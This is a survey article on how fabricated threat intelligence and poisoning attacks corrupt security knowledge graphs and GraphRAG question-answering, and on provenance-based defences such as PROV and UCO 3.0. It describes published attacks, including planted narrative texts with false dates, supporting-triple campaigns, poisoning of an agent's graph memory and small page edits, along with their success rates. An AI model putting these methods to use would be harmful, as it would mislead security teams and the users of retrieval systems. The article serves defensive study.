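# Defending security knowledge graphs against fabricated claims: provenance, trust scores, and novelty and consistency checks

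## How a false security claim gets into a knowledge graph

Cyber threat intelligence (CTI) is information about attackers, malware, software vulnerabilities and the remedies for them. Security companies publish it in technical reports, software makers such as Microsoft and Adobe issue bulletins, and journalists and independent researchers write blog posts. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a public list of known vulnerabilities, each with a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. A good deal of CTI also circulates on social media and in hacker forums, where anyone can post.

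Organisations share intelligence because each sees little on its own. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who opens a PDF attachment. A script in the file downloads malware, which contacts its operator's server, finds a database with a known flaw and copies out gigabytes of data. The victim's analysts can warn others by publishing the server's address, the flaw's CVE number and the order of events. In the example, a recipient first checks that the warning is authentic, but software that continuously collects reports from the web doesn't do this unless someone builds in the check.

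Reports are written in prose, which is hard to query. An analyst who wanted to find every campaign that used a certain tool would have to read thousands of pages. Many teams therefore convert reports into a security knowledge graph, a database of entities joined by named relationships. *Ranked by the Matcher* (Hakim and Song, 2026) calls this practice routine in security operations. Each statement in the graph is a triple, made of a subject, a relationship and an object, as in "Pegasus uses iMessage", where Pegasus is spyware.

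An ontology is the schema that lists the kinds of entity and relationship the graph may contain. Most security ontologies draw on STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format for exchanging threat intelligence. A STIX file holds the malware, the campaign and the link between them as separate labelled items, so software can load them without interpreting prose. The Unified Cybersecurity Ontology (UCO) was originally built on STIX 1.2, and *RelExt* (Pingle, Piplai et al., 2019) updated it with the classes and relationships of STIX 2.0. Its classes include malware, vulnerability, campaign (a group of related malicious activities) and attack pattern (the steps of an attack). Rules limit what each relationship may join. For example, "hasVulnerability" runs from software to a vulnerability, and "attributed-to" from a campaign to a threat actor. These rules keep out nonsense,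 such as a relationship between a campaign and a version number, but they don't test whether a claim is true. A triple that attributes a campaign to the wrong country's hackers still satisfies the ontology.

### From a report to an answer

Software called an extraction pipeline turns text into triples. The design from a research group at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County matters most here because the same group later attacked it.

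The pipeline starts by finding entities. A model labels every word in the report as the beginning of an entity, the continuation of one, or neither. *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Arazzi, Arikkat and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a headline about a "QR code Phishing attack", where "QR" begins an entity of the type "attack type", and "code" and "Phishing" continue it. A pattern search can find items with a fixed format, such as CVE numbers and IP addresses, without a trained model.

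Next, the pipeline decides how each pair of entities is related. RelExt, the group's tool for this, first discards pairs that the ontology forbids or whose entities are more than 35 words apart. It then replaces each remaining entity with an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. A small neural network takes the two embeddings, joined end to end, and outputs one relationship from a fixed list. The input does not include the sentence that connected the two entities, so if a report stated that a piece of malware does *not* use a certain tool, RelExt would produce the same triple as if the report stated that it does. RelExt also assigned a relationship to 1,127 of the 1,287 pairs it was given from a description of the Dark Caracal malware.

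The pipeline builds a graph from each report and merges these graphs wherever they share an entity. *Creating Cybersecurity Knowledge Graphs from Malware After Action Reports* (Piplai, Mittal and colleagues, 2019) shows that the merged graph can answer questions that no single report could. The hard part is recognising when two names refer to the same thing. Hakim and Song's pipeline checks a table of known aliases, then merges names whose embeddings are sufficiently similar, but only if they are of the same type, so that it doesn't merge a piece of malware with a company.

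Finally, a user queries the graph, traditionally in a formal language such as SPARQL, which returns every entity that fits a pattern. In a newer method, GraphRAG (graph-based retrieval-augmented generation), a language model answers questions from a graph built out of documents. The user then gets a paragraph of fluent prose, where a false triple is harder to notice than in a list.

### How often honest extraction goes wrong

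Researchers usually grade extraction by precision, the share of extracted triples that are correct, and recall, the share of the triples in the text that the software found. The F1 score combines the two.

Systems with a fixed list of relationships tend to report an F1 of around 80%. *ThreatKG* (2022) reached 79% over 17 relationship classes, and 85% after its developers used a program to label more training data. CyberRel, a model that finds entities and relationships in one pass, scored 81% according to Arazzi and colleagues, who also list a rule-based method with an accuracy of 33%. A high overall score can hide frequent errors on particular relationships. RelExt's overall accuracy was between 91% and 96%, depending on how Pingle and colleagues divided their data, but its precision was 100% for "uses", 55% for "mitigates" and 49% for "hasProduct", which means about half of its "hasProduct"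 triples were wrong.

Extraction is less accurate on open-ended reports. Hakim and Song ran a pipeline based on OpenAI's GPT-4o over 149 threat reports in which annotators had marked 1,824 triples, and it reached 53% precision, 43% recall and an F1 of 47%. Hakim and Song also rescored the output of CTIKG, another extraction system, and measured 51% precision, compared with the 92% its developers had reported.

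Some of that gap comes from how the triples are scored. Suppose the software extracts "APT29 uses Cobalt Strike" and the annotator wrote "APT29 deployed Cobalt Strike Beacon". Whether these match depends on the scoring rule, and Hakim and Song found that the F1 of a single fixed set of triples ranged from 16% to 70% across rules. On a separate set of examples, the strictest rule missed 40% of the matches that human reviewers accepted. "Half the triples are wrong" is therefore a pessimistic reading, but 92% is still too optimistic for anyone running such a graph to plan on.

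Splitting extraction into steps adds to the errors, because a mistake in finding entities carries over into the relationships. *Context-aware Entity-Relation Extraction for Threat Intelligence Knowledge Graphs* (Mouiche and Saad, 2026) still describes this as a main weakness of pipelines. Many recent systems instead use a large language model to write triples directly. *CTINexus* (2024) lets the model word the relationship freely, whereas the older system LADDER had to choose from ten relationships. Free wording can capture more of a report, but it makes the ontology's rules harder to apply.

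Better language models have not solved the problem either. Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, tested two cheap recent models on 315 full-length reports, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol as a stronger comparison. The task was to list the attacker groups, vulnerabilities and attack techniques involved in each incident. The models found most of the correct entities, with recall above 80%, but most of what they listed was counted as wrong, with precision between 3% and 34%. One of them listed an average of 15 vulnerabilities per report, while the reference answer never had more than two. The scoring was harsh because the reference answers covered only the main entities of each incident. Only about 1% of the errors had no basis in the text, while 66% were background mentions, which are real names from the report that had nothing to do with the incident. For example, a report on this year's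 intrusion mentions an old vulnerability in passing, and the model links it to the new intrusion.

Poisoning, the deliberate corruption of the data that a system learns from or consults, is harder to detect because a planted triple can look just like an honest mistake. Both can be false, well-formed and traceable to a real sentence in a real report. The graph that Pingle and colleagues built to demonstrate RelExt contains two false triples that nobody planted: "Adobe Flash Player hasVulnerability sensitive data" and "WhatsApp hasVulnerability phishing messages".

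Cleaning up first and looking for poison afterwards is not easy either. Hakim and Song added hand-written rules to discard or flag suspect triples. Of the triples that the rules removed, 31% to 47% were correct with the four models they reached through online services, and 55% to 69% were correct with three smaller models on their own hardware.

### One false report, step by step

In 2021, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues tested what happened when they fed a fabricated report to their group's pipeline (*Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*). The worry about fabricated reports had some basis, since Google's Threat Analysis Group had that January exposed government-backed actors who ran fake security-research accounts and blogs.

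The researchers wrote the fake texts with the small, 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. They spent 23 hours fine-tuning it, or continuing its training on specialised text, using 500 security news articles, 16,000 vulnerability records and 500 technical reports on sophisticated attacker groups. They then gave the model the opening of a genuine text and had it write the rest. Given a sentence about APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group, it placed the group in Moscow. Given the record of a flaw in a WordPress quiz plugin, it named the right product but the wrong version and the wrong kind of attack.

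The researchers followed an example about SolarWinds through the pipeline. SolarWinds makes network-monitoring software, which attackers had used to break into many organisations. In reality, security experts took over a domain that the attackers relied on and turned it into a "killswitch". GPT-2 instead described the killswitch as a "service" in which a malicious user clicks an icon to connect a page to a target. The pipeline still processed this sentence, although it means very little.

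The entity finder labelled "SolarWinds hack" as a campaign, and "clicks an icon" and "connect the service" as attack patterns. The relationship classifier then produced the triples "SolarWinds hack uses clicks an icon" and "SolarWinds hack uses connect the service". These false triples joined the graph's existing entry for the SolarWinds hack, which genuine reports had already linked to the company's Orion software, malicious code and a weak password.

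Ranade and colleagues then queried the graph for campaigns that used "clicks an icon", and it returned the SolarWinds hack. When they queried it for the hack's attack patterns, it returned two from genuine reports and two from GPT-2, with nothing to tell them apart. Analysts write detection rules from answers like these, and alerting systems draw on the same graph, so false claims can affect both the rules and the alerts.

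The entity finder identifies what type of thing a phrase refers to, the classifier picks the relationship that fits a pair of entities, and the merging step checks whether two names match. A false claim in the right vocabulary gets through all three steps even when they all work correctly, because none of them checks whether a claim is true.

Ranade and colleagues showed that the attack can work, but they did not measure how often it would. They traced one sentence through one pipeline and inserted it themselves, so it is unclear how often a crawler would pick up such a text in the wild. The false triples are also too vague to do much harm, but an attacker with a specific goal would choose entities to suit it, as in later attacks.

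### Could professionals tell?

Ranade and colleagues tested whether human reviewers would catch fake text like the SolarWinds sentence. Their ten participants were cybersecurity professionals and threat hunters with 2 to 30 years of experience, averaging 15. Each participant read 56 texts of up to 500 words, half genuine and half generated by GPT-2, and labelled each one true or fake. They worked alone and could not use search engines. No participant saw both a genuine text and the fake generated from its first sentence.

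| | Labelled true | Labelled fake |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine texts (280 judgements) | 206 (74%) | 74 (26%) |
| GPT-2 texts (280 judgements) | 220 (79%) | 60 (21%) |

*A Dynamic Pipeline for Cybersecurity Information Extraction and Understanding*, Ranade and Piplai's slides for a talk on the work, presents the bottom row as 60 of 280 generated samples spotted. The 280 are judgements, 28 from each of ten people, so there were far fewer distinct fakes. The paper also gives an overall accuracy of 36.8%, but its own counts of 266 correct labels out of 560 give 47.5%.

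Either figure is worse than a coin toss, but a coin toss would accept half the texts, and the participants accepted about three quarters. They accepted fakes slightly more often than genuine texts, rejecting 60 fakes and 74 genuine texts. A team that relied on reviewers like these would have let in most of the fake intelligence and held back about a quarter of the real intelligence.

Participants could not look things up, whereas an analyst at work could quickly disprove the claim that APT41 operates from Moscow. The sample was also small, at ten people. The most useful finding may be that the fakes participants caught had more linguistic errors than those they missed. Most of the fakes mentioned unrelated products and attack methods, which an expert might have noticed, but participants tended to accept them if the sentences read smoothly.

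That makes the study dated and probably optimistic. An attacker in 2026 can avoid the clumsy sentences that made GPT-2's text recognizable, and a current model needs no special training to write like a security vendor. It can also produce the machine-readable version. When Vasan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 an analyst's findings to convert into STIX, every model produced files that preserved the findings. Invented findings would presumably convert just as well.

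The software that reads reports has also changed, and an attacker can now mislead it without fabricating a whole report. Qian took 45 cases in which a model had extracted something with high confidence and added one sentence to the report that gave it a false attribution. The judgement flipped in at least 95.6% of them. Even when the added sentence explicitly described a fake vulnerability as unrelated to the incident, models linked the two in up to 26.7% of cases.

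### The defences its authors proposed

Ranade and colleagues closed their paper with two sentences suggesting two defences, and described no mechanism for either. The first was to look for the linguistic slips that language models make and people rarely do, which is less useful now for the reasons just given. The second was to combine "novelty, consistency, provenance, and trust". Novelty is how far a new text departs from what the graph already holds. A claim is consistent if it doesn't contradict itself, the graph or outside evidence. Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and how it reached the graph, and trust is a score for how willing the user is to believe the source.

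The slides by Ranade and Piplai list two further defenses as work in progress, trust scores for individual relationships and a graph neural network, which is a model that computes a representation of each entity from those of its neighbours. As future work, they propose adding classes to the ontology for the source of a piece of information. This would address the most obvious failure in the SolarWinds example, where an analyst looking at four attack patterns could not see which report each one came from. Members of the group pursued the neural network in *Cybersecurity Knowledge Graph Improvement with Graph Neural Networks* (Dasgupta, Piplai and colleagues) and source tracking in *Combating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence using Provenance in Cybersecurity Knowledge Graphs* (Mitra, Piplai and colleagues). The second paper presents a system that stores the provenance of threat intelligence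 alongside the intelligence itself.

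## Which attackers a defence has to plan for

Ranade and colleagues inserted their fake SolarWinds text into the pipeline themselves. A real attacker has to get a false claim in from outside, and the route determines which evidence a defender can still rely on. For example, someone who posts one false article can't control what other people write on the subject, but an attacker with the stolen password to a software maker's blog can publish under a name that readers already trust. Four kinds of attacker cover most possibilities: those who publish one false text, publish many texts that support one another, impersonate or take over a trusted source, or write to the graph directly.

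Any of them might want to hide an attack, for example by making the graph list the wrong technique for a piece of malware, so that analysts watch for the wrong thing. They might want to discredit a harmless product by falsely listing a vulnerability for it, hoping that customers will block or drop it. Or they might only want to waste analysts' time, which false claims can do even if nobody believes them, as long as someone has to check them.

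Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of targeted questions that the system answers wrongly after the attack. Some count any wrong answer and others count only the answer the attacker chose, so rates from different papers are hard to compare.

### One false text

An attacker who plants a single text needs a language model and an account on a site that the graph's crawler reads, such as a blog or forum. In *False Alarms, Real Damage*, Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025) needed one chatbot query to produce each fake message.

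The attack targeted the classifier that many pipelines run first to discard posts unrelated to security. GPT-4o rewrote each of 11,074 genuine security tweets so that it still looked like a security alert but was about something else. One example announces a "Remote Configuration Expansion (RCE) Module" with a performance rating of 10/10, imitating a notice about remote code execution with a severity of 10/10. Three professionals removed the 1,340 least convincing texts. A classifier built for security tweets accepted 97% of the rest, while GPT-4o accepted 75% and GPT-5-mini 68%. These rates measure how often irrelevant posts pass a filter, not how often false triples enter a graph. A made-up configuration module would mislead few people, but it would take up an analyst's time.

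Getting a chosen falsehood into an answer is harder, partly because of how GraphRAG works. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested PoisonedRAG, an older attack that plants text repeating the expected question and giving a wrong answer. With five short copies per question, the attack succeeded on 97.4% of the cybersecurity questions against an ordinary retrieval system, but 68.4% against GraphRAG. GraphRAG's extraction step sometimes drops the planted claim. It also ranks relationships partly by how many connections their entities have, so a claim about a rarely mentioned entity tends to rank low.

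In *KEPo*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) designed an attack to overcome those two obstacles with a single text of 100 to 120 words. The text tells a short invented history, with a true fact in the middle and the false claim as the latest development. Because the graph already contains the true fact, the false claim gets connected to the relevant part of the graph. Microsoft's GraphRAG then gave the attacker's chosen answer to 72.2% of questions in local search, which retrieves the entities and relationships closest to the question. It did so for 31.7% in global search, which uses summaries of whole regions of the graph, because one short text makes up little of a summary.

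Chen and colleagues used questions about stories, medicine and general knowledge, so the rates for security reports could differ. They also let the attacker query the system to learn its current answer, which an outsider usually can't do with a security team's private graph.

Some systems let users add to a graph by talking to an AI agent that stores its memory as entities and relationships. Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ShadowMerge*, sent such an agent one ordinary message from a regular account. The message used the same entity and kind of relationship as a true claim in memory but gave a different value. When another user later asked about that entity, the agent gave the attacker's answer 93.8% of the time, on average over 565 medical, shopping and tool-use questions. A plainly worded false claim worked 28.9% of the time. Rephrasing the message before storing it made no difference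 on average, because the relationship stayed the same. The agent still answered 97.3% of unrelated questions correctly, so users would have had little reason to suspect anything.

However, the memories in this experiment were small. Each began with 20 background conversations and only one true statement about the targeted entity to set against the false one. Doubling the number of background conversations didn't stop the attack, but a security graph may hold dozens of reports on a well-known piece of malware. The result applies most directly to a team whose shared assistant remembers whatever analysts tell it, especially about new threats with little coverage.

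### Many texts that support one another

Extra texts take little effort to write. The attacker mainly needs more accounts or websites, and the patience not to publish everything on the same day.

Liang and colleagues designed an attack, GRAGPoison, that exploits the fact that many questions depend on the same relationship. In their example, the graph holds the triple "Stuxnet uses DLL injection". Stuxnet is malware, and DLL injection is a way of running malicious code inside another program. Advice on detecting Stuxnet and advice on stopping it both depend on that triple. An attacker who adds a competing triple, "Stuxnet uses process hollowing", can corrupt both answers, so that defenders prepare for the wrong technique.

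The competing triple alone rarely changes the answer, so GRAGPoison adds texts that connect the false technique to other entities to make it look as well established as the true one. Adding three of these supporting relationships raised the success rate by 40 to 60 percentage points. With the default of five, the attack produced a wrong answer to 96.4% of the cybersecurity questions, and a version that aimed for one particular wrong answer succeeded on 95.0%. GRAGPoison used about 117 tokens (words or pieces of words) of planted text per question, compared with 138 for PoisonedRAG. On these questions, the attack worked as well when the attacker used Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, as it did with GPT-4o.

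Supporting a single false claim seems to help an attack much more than linking different false claims to each other. When Chen and colleagues linked several of their invented histories, the local-search success rate rose only from 72.2% to 73.1%.

All these rates come from the people who designed the attacks, and a separate test produced much lower ones. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested attacks on a system that answers questions about UK building standards using LightRAG, a lighter relative of GraphRAG. Planting five passages per question, in the style of PoisonedRAG, succeeded on 33 of 150 questions, and an imitation of GRAGPoison succeeded on 22. Under the study's strict scoring, an attack succeeded only if the answer contained the attacker's value, left out the correct one and wasn't a refusal.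 The study fixed its hypotheses and thresholds before running any attack. A test of one system in one field isn't conclusive, but a defender shouldn't assume that nine attempts in ten will work.

An attacker can also flood analysts with repeated reports of real events. Shafee and colleagues generated 110,740 paraphrases of genuine security tweets, and the specialised classifier accepted 88% of them. Paraphrases of true warnings are mostly true, so fact-checking would not remove most of them, and analysts would still have to work out which alerts describe the same event.

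Sending many junk texts can do more lasting damage if the team retrains its classifier on alerts that analysts have confirmed. Shafee and colleagues added their junk texts to the training data in stages. After 4,500 texts the classifier's F1 was still 90%, but after all 9,402 it was 57%, and the number of genuine security posts it missed had risen from 734 to 5,537. This would help an attacker who wants to hide something, because the missed warnings would never reach the graph. However, the experiment assumes that analysts would confirm thousands of junk alerts. The three professionals who approved the texts knew they were fake and judged only whether they resembled security messages.

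### Why a false update is convincing

KEPo and GRAGPoison both present the false claim as news. In the Stuxnet example, the planted text gives a date after which the malware supposedly switched techniques and attributes the change to an update. When Liang and colleagues left out the dates, the attack's success rate on cybersecurity questions fell by 32.9 points, more than for any other part of the wording they tested. Leaving out the reason for the change lowered it by 23.5 points, while leaving out the statement that the old technique no longer applied lowered it by only 1.1. Dates mattered less in other subjects. On medical questions, leaving them out lowered the success rate by 4.9 points.

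Two reports that name different techniques conflict if both describe the present, but if one is dated 2023 and the other 2026, both can be right. A check for contradictions then has nothing to flag, and a language model looking for the current state of affairs will tend to pick the later report. Liang and colleagues add that a model relies more on retrieved text for events after its training data ends, because it has no knowledge of its own about them.

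Chen and colleagues offer a statistical explanation. They measure how unexpected a new text Y is, given the existing facts X, by its conditional perplexity:

C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)

Here p is the probability that a language model assigns to the text, and |Y| is the text's length in tokens. A bare contradiction of known facts is improbable, so its perplexity is high. A story that leads from the known facts to the false claim consists of more probable steps, so its perplexity is lower. They assume this in their derivation rather than measuring it, and part of the reduction comes from averaging over a longer text. Their experiments are better evidence. On one set of story questions in LightRAG, local-search success fell from 63.3% to 36.6% when they removed the invented steps before and after the true fact.

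Security is especially vulnerable to false claims that something has changed, because genuine reports also describe changes. Malware authors change their techniques, software makers release patches, and investigators revise their view of who was behind an attack. A team that rejected every claim of change would soon have an outdated graph. Building regulations have a similar weakness because governments amend them. When invented amendment notices were planted in three cases, all 18 answers repeated them. Many of these answers also gave the correct value, so a score based on values alone counted them as right.

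A persuasive story about a false technique works best when a language model reads the text or the descriptions stored in the graph. RelExt ignores the wording between two entities, so it would store both the false technique and the true one without the story.

### A trusted source, faked or taken over

An attacker who controls a trusted source doesn't need to outnumber honest publishers. Gaining that control takes much more effort for some sources than for others. Taking over a software maker's website requires a break-in, and establishing a convincing fake identity as a researcher may take months, but anyone can edit most pages on Wikipedia.

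Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, measured the effect of small edits to existing pages. In their targeted attack, a language model rewrote a few passages about an entity so that GraphRAG would answer a particular question wrongly. The attack succeeded 91.3% of the time on average across three texts: *The Little Prince* and Wikipedia's articles on the 2007–2008 financial crisis and the Japanese asset price bubble. Editing one passage was enough for 55.8% of the questions, and editing three was enough for 91.2%. The paper's headline figure, 48 changed words out of 94,496, is the smallest edit on *The Little Prince*. The average edit changed 155 words in that book, and 325 and 334 words in the two Wikipedia articles.

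Their other attack slightly changes pronouns and names, without adding any false claim, so that the pipeline fails to recognise that two mentions refer to the same thing. Wen and colleagues changed 60 of the 134,072 words in Wikipedia's article on the Russo-Ukrainian War, and only 28% of the original graph's relationships survived. The share of questions that GraphRAG answered correctly fell from 95% to 50%. With 20 to 30 questions per document, that is a loss of about 9 to 14 answers, so the effect is large but the exact figure is unreliable. In a security graph, an analyst who looked up an attacker group might miss half its known activity because the graph stored it under a second name. A fact-checker who read the edited article would find little to object to. The automatic detectors that Wen and colleagues tried caught between 4% and 12% of the altered passages across the two attacks.

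The targeted attack has a practical limit, because Wen and colleagues chose which passages to edit by analysing how entities were connected in the finished graph. Chen and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it requires access to the database. An attacker could build a rough copy of the graph from public pages, but this would be less useful against a team that draws on thousands of sources. Each graph in the experiment also came from a single document, so no other source could contradict the edits.

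### Direct access to the graph

An attacker who can write to the database bypasses crawling and extraction. This access is the hardest to obtain because it takes a break-in, a dishonest employee or control of a program with write permission. Luo and colleagues excluded it from their study because their attacker had only an ordinary user account.

*Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much damage false entries can do, although its aim is to protect graphs. It proposes that companies add false entities and relationships to their own graphs, so that a thief who copies one gets wrong answers. The owner uses a secret key to identify and filter out the false entries. Without the key, four language models gave wrong answers to 94% to 96% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. Detectors that looked for unusual structure or meaning found fewer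 than 4.1% of the false entries, and about 80% remained after attempts to clean the graph.

Wang and colleagues had advantages that an intruder might lack. They chose enough entities to touch every relationship in the graph, generated several false entries for each, and kept the one that changed the answers most. Adding false entries for that many entities could expose an intruder. But an intruder who wants to hide one campaign needs to change only the entries about that campaign, and can delete true triples as well as add false ones.

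### What has happened outside the laboratory

All the success rates above come from experiments. Shafee and colleagues note that organisations rarely disclose confirmed poisoning of a threat-intelligence platform. Their paper describes a cruder deception, in which criminals and scammers on web forums claim to have breached a large company, or offer "fresh" stolen data that is invented or years old. News outlets repeat the claim and intelligence feeds pick it up before anyone has verified it, so defenders spend time on a breach that never happened. A graph that counts sources may also record several that appear to agree, even though they all repeat one forum post.

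Attackers have also impersonated security researchers. In January 2021, Google exposed a fake research blog and linked it to attackers in North Korea. The blog carried analyses of publicly known vulnerabilities and guest posts by genuine researchers who didn't know who was behind it. The attackers also shared a video of a supposedly working attack on Windows Defender, which Google judged to be fake. They aimed to infect the computers of researchers who trusted them, not to corrupt anyone's data, but a crawler that collected security blogs could have taken in the same posts.

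Someone has also flooded a malware-sharing service, where companies and researchers upload suspicious files for others to study. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee investigated an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. They found that somebody had used a tool to make many variants of one file and uploaded them within a short time. Some variants didn't run, but security software still classified them as part of that family.

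False vulnerability reports have also become a burden. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for vulnerability reports after a stream of AI-written submissions about flaws that didn't exist. The senders mostly wanted the reward, and the maintainers read the reports before anything entered a public database. If a crawler collected such claims from blogs, no maintainer would review them first.

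None of these cases shows an attacker planting a false triple in a security team's graph and changing a decision as a result. That is only mildly reassuring, because a team that acted on a false answer might never find out.

### The evidence each attacker controls

| Attacker | Wording and dates of the claim | Agreement between sources | Identity of the source | Triples and records in the graph |
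|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes one false text | Yes | Only if others repeat the claim | Only the attacker's own account | Only what the pipeline extracts from that text |
| Publishes many supporting texts | Yes | Yes, among the attacker's own sources | Only the attacker's own accounts | Many of the connections around the false claim |
| Impersonates or takes over a trusted source | Yes | Only if others repeat the claim | Yes | Whatever the pipeline extracts from that source |
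| Writes to the graph directly | Yes, as stored in the graph | Can fake it inside the graph, but not outside | Can forge it in the graph's records unless something protects them | Yes, including deletions |

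## Recording the source of every claim

An attacker who plants a false report controls its wording and dates, but usually has to publish it from their own account or website. Defenders can use that source as evidence only if the knowledge graph records it, and the graph in Ranade and colleagues' SolarWinds example didn't.

A provenance record lets a security team check a doubtful triple against the original text, and remove what came from a source that turns out to be false. It doesn't show that a claim is true. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (Vitali and Pasqual, 2026) points out that in a statement of the form "according to X, the claim holds", the attribution and the claim can be right or wrong independently. For example, Archbishop Ussher did date the creation of the Earth to 4004 BC, but the date is wrong. Picasso did paint *Guernica*, but anyone who cites the biographer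 Giorgio Vasari for it has the wrong source, because Vasari died in 1574.

### What to record

According to Vitali and Pasqual, the most widely adopted model for such records is PROV, a vocabulary from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. PROV divides the world into entities, activities and agents. A PROV entity is anything with an origin, such as a document or a triple, so the word is broader here than in the rest of the graph. Activities are processes such as an extraction run, and agents are the people, organisations or programs responsible for them. The record for one triple might look like this:

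```
triple                wasGeneratedBy      extraction run
extraction run        used                saved copy of report
extraction run        wasAssociatedWith   extraction software
extraction software   actedOnBehalfOf     security team
saved copy of report  wasDerivedFrom      web page
web page              wasAttributedTo     publisher
web page              wasDerivedFrom      earlier report
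```

The saved copy matters because a publisher can edit or delete a web page after the crawler has downloaded it. *CortexCTI* (2026), a graph that links public catalogues of vulnerabilities, weaknesses and attack techniques, keeps the full original record behind every link and is built from fixed snapshots of its sources. An analyst can then check a link against the text the software processed.

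An attacker can also invent the date printed on a report, as in GRAGPoison. The time when the crawler fetched the page is harder for an outsider to fake, so a team should store both.

Checking a triple is also slow when its only source is a link to a forty-page report. *TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026) describes a pipeline that extracts triples sentence by sentence and stores each one with its source sentence and the document, section, paragraph and sentence number.

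Teams most easily leave out the extraction run, but if a software update introduces an error, they need it to find every triple that version produced. *TRACE-CTI* (Valletta, Longo and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph that keeps this information for software that matches sentences in threat reports to techniques in ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attacker behaviour. The graph stores each language model output as a separate object, linked to the sentence, the run, the prompting method and the background text the model received.

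TRACE-CTI loaded 82,260 outputs from 72 runs over 65 reports. Each configuration ran three times with identical results, so only 27,420 of the claims were distinct. TRACE-CTI counts each combination of search tool and language model once, however often it runs. Counting every output as a vote would have tripled the apparent support for every claim.

Even agreement between different models doesn't show that a claim is true. When Valletta and colleagues accepted a technique that any of six combinations had found, 25.3% of the results matched the human annotations. When they required all six to agree, 90.6% matched, but recall fell from 88.2% to 16.3%. The annotators had marked which techniques each report described, so the test measured whether the software read the reports correctly. If a report contains a clearly written fabricated claim, six models can all extract it and agree.

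### How UCO 3.0 stores sources

Mitra and colleagues took the ontology behind RelExt, UCO 2.0, and added classes for the source of a report. Their version, UCO 3.0, gives each report an Intelligence-Id, a unique identifier to which everything else connects. The other new classes hold its URL, the publishing organisation, the author, the country, the date of publication and the type of document, such as a blog post or an after-action report (a technical account of an attack written afterwards). There is also a provenance score, which rates the source. The main relationships are:

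| Relationship | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| mentionedIntelligence | Any UCO 2.0 entity | Intelligence-Id |
| mentionedUrl | Intelligence-Id | URL |
| wasGeneratedBy | URL | Organisation |
| usedBy | URL | Organisation |
| authorName | URL | Author |
| wasDerivedFrom | URL | URL |
| countryOfOrigin | Organisation | Country |
| isTypeOf | URL | Type of document |
| createdOn | URL | Date of publication |

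Some of these names come from PROV, but not always with the same meaning. In PROV, "wasGeneratedBy" links a thing to the process that produced it, whereas in UCO 3.0 it links a web address to a publisher. A team that combines UCO 3.0 with other PROV data has to translate between the two. UCO 3.0 also has no class for the extraction run or the sentence.

The pipeline fills in these classes in three steps. First, a retrained entity finder picks out the provenance details along with the malware and tools. A modified RelExt then connects them and links every entity found in the report to that report's Intelligence-Id. Finally, a fusion step joins this small provenance graph to the main one wherever they share an entity. The existing security triples don't change. An entity that appears in several reports has several Intelligence-Ids.

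The software extracts provenance details from the text of a source, so a fake report could include a famous author's name. The web address that the crawler contacted is better evidence than a byline, and it would be more careful to record details the team observed separately from those stated in the document. An attacker with access to the database could forge either kind of detail.

Mitra and colleagues demonstrated the system on two after-action reports from Lookout, a mobile security company: an April 2017 report on the Android version of the Pegasus spyware and a January 2018 report on Dark Caracal. In the merged graph, Pegasus uses Skype, SMS and SSH, among other tools. Each of these entities links to the identifier "Intl-102121", which links to the report's URL, then to Lookout and the United States. The Dark Caracal report has its own identifier, and its URL has "wasDerivedFrom" links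 to four other pages.

They then presented two queries. The first searched for malware named in after-action reports and returned Dark Caracal and Pegasus. The second searched for reports on Pegasus with a particular publication date and returned the address of Lookout's report. Both queries contain syntax errors as printed, so they are better treated as sketches than copied.

The paper shows that a graph can return sources with its answers. Despite its title, the paper doesn't measure whether this helps detect fake intelligence. The example graph contains two genuine reports and no fake ones, and nobody tested whether analysts with access to the sources made better decisions.

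Recording sources this way would have helped with the SolarWinds example. The phrase "clicks an icon" became an entity only because of GPT-2's text, so its only Intelligence-Id would have identified that text as the source. But this depends on the fake text introducing a new entity. An attacker who falsely connects two familiar entities, as GRAGPoison did with Stuxnet and process hollowing, creates no entity that traces only to the fake text.

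### When both entities are already familiar

Suppose a security vendor finds a piece of malware, GreyFinch, on laptops that also have a product called AcmeVPN. (Both names are invented.) The vendor's report mentions the product but doesn't connect it to the malware's activity. Later, a fake blog post announces that GreyFinch uses AcmeVPN to send out stolen files. The extraction software reads both texts correctly and takes the false triple only from the blog post. Under UCO 3.0, the graph then contains:

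```
GreyFinch   uses                    AcmeVPN
GreyFinch   mentionedIntelligence   Intl-1 (vendor report)
GreyFinch   mentionedIntelligence   Intl-2 (fake post)
AcmeVPN     mentionedIntelligence   Intl-1 (vendor report)
AcmeVPN     mentionedIntelligence   Intl-2 (fake post)
```

The graph would contain the same five triples if the vendor had made the claim and the blog post had only mentioned the two names, or if both had made the claim. The graph doesn't record which sources made the claim, so no query can recover that information.

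Removing the fake post makes the problem worse. If the team deletes the two links to Intl-2, the false triple remains, and because both of its entities now lead only to the vendor's report, it appears to come from a reputable source. The team could instead delete every triple whose two entities both appear in the fake post, but then an attacker could get true triples deleted by mentioning well-known malware and tools in a post that was sure to be exposed as fake.

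*Composable Trust Infrastructure for Manufacturing Knowledge Graphs* (2026) records sources by entity for a factory graph fed by eleven industrial data sources. It cites earlier work by Hartig and Zhao, who found that tracking every triple is more precise but takes more computation. Recording sources by entity may suit a factory, where a given machine's data tends to come from a known system. But in threat intelligence, thousands of reports can mention the same product, and attackers want to change the relationships between entities.

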